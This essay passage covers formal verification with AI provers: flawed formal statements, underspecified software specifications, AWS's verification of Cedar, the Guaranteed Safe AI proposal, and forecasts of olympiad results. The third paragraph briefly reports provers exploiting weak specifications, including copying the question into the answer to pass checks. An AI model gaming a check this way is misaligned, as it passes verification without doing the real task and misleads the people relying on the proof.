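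The formal statement of a theorem still has to be right. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement and somebody would eventually ask why.

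Longer statements are harder to check by eye. In 2026 Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the most exotic groups. He thought the best evidence that the statement is right was that Axiom's system had proved it, because if a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false.

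Software specifications usually go wrong in the opposite direction, by requiring too little. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a prover could verify it in seconds. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Leaving out a requirement makes the proof easier, so a successful proof doesn't reveal the omission. An AI that searches for any program it can verify is likely to find such gaps, just as some provers answered olympiad problems by copying the question into the answer.

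Everyone knows what sorting means, so that gap is easy to spot, but larger systems need more care. Lean's website describes how Amazon's cloud business, AWS, verifies Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. AWS engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean and prove security properties of the model. They then run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results. The proofs cover only the model, so the engineers rely on this testing to check that the production code behaves the same way.

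The most ambitious plans would extend this to AI itself. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, including Christian Szegedy, propose three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proposal relies largely on AI to find such proofs. People need not trust the AI that wrote a proof if they trust the program that checks it.

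That assumption looks much safer now than in 2024. Claude wrote millions of lines that nobody had to take on trust. But mathematical proofs don't need a world model, and their specifications are unusually short and clear. To prove that a household robot never injures anyone, someone would have to define injury and describe how people, floors and furniture behave. If the description leaves out wet floors, the robot may still knock somebody over even though the proof is valid.

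AI can help to draft specifications and world models, but Lean can't check whether a draft captures what people want, so people or fallible grader models have to judge that. In 2025, Rute listed correcting a faulty formal statement among the tasks that are hard to verify. Better provers will therefore bring strong guarantees soonest where the specification is short and stable, as it is for sorting, cryptography or access rules. They will do much less to support a general claim that an AI system is safe.

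### What a better forecast would have asked

Predicting whether provers or language models would reach gold first combined two harder questions about when each would do so. Forecasters were roughly right about provers, since Aristotle solved five problems in July 2025, but wrong about how soon language models would do the same.

Suppose that in June 2025 someone gave provers a 70% chance of gold that year and language models 15%, and treated the two as independent. The four possible outcomes would then have these probabilities:

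| Outcome in 2025 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only a prover reaches gold | 59.5% |
| Only a language model reaches gold | 4.5% |
| Both reach gold | 10.5% |
| Neither reaches gold | 25.5% |

If Aristotle's five solutions count, the third outcome occurred, in which both approaches succeeded. At 10.5%, this is a surprise, but a smaller one than the 4.5% outcome suggested by headlines about language models beating provers. When both succeed at the same contest, their order depends on announcement dates and embargoes, which nobody was trying to forecast. It is also a poor assumption that the two successes were independent, because provers had begun to rely on general models, and progress in those models made both successes more likely. A forecaster who allowed for this would have given the third outcome a higher probability.

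Forecasts of dates can fail even when they make no assumption about method. Mowshowitz reports that as recently as July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and that just before Alpöge announced his, they expected one around 2035. He adds that many of them had probably not updated their forecasts. After the announcement, traders on a prediction market raised their estimate of the chance that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 from about 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought the old estimate was too low and the new one an overreaction.

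Asher made a better forecast in the July 2025 forum discussion, saying it would be surprising if a model could solve a hard conjecture but not write the proof in Lean. Jiang objected that plenty of people can do the first and not the second. Asher predicted only that the two skills would come together, not when or which would come first, and in the Riemann case they did so sixteen months later.

Forecasts about methods should also be conditional on investment. Suppose someone is 70% confident that provers are the better method given equal resources. If companies spend equally, provers might reach gold first 80% of the time when this belief is true and 20% when it is false. A win for natural-language models should then cut the person's confidence to about 37%. If most of the money goes to general models instead, provers might reach gold first only 30% of the time when they are the better method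 and 15% when they are not. The same result should then lower the person's confidence only to about 66%.

The companies don't publish their budgets, so nobody outside them knows which case is closer to the truth. Forecasters can instead make their questions conditional on events they can observe. For the 2025 olympiad, one question could have been conditional on Google entering AlphaProof, and another on a prover finishing within the students' time limit with the statements supplied by the IMO. Neither condition was met, so neither question would have counted for or against provers. That describes the result more accurately than a failed 70% forecast does.
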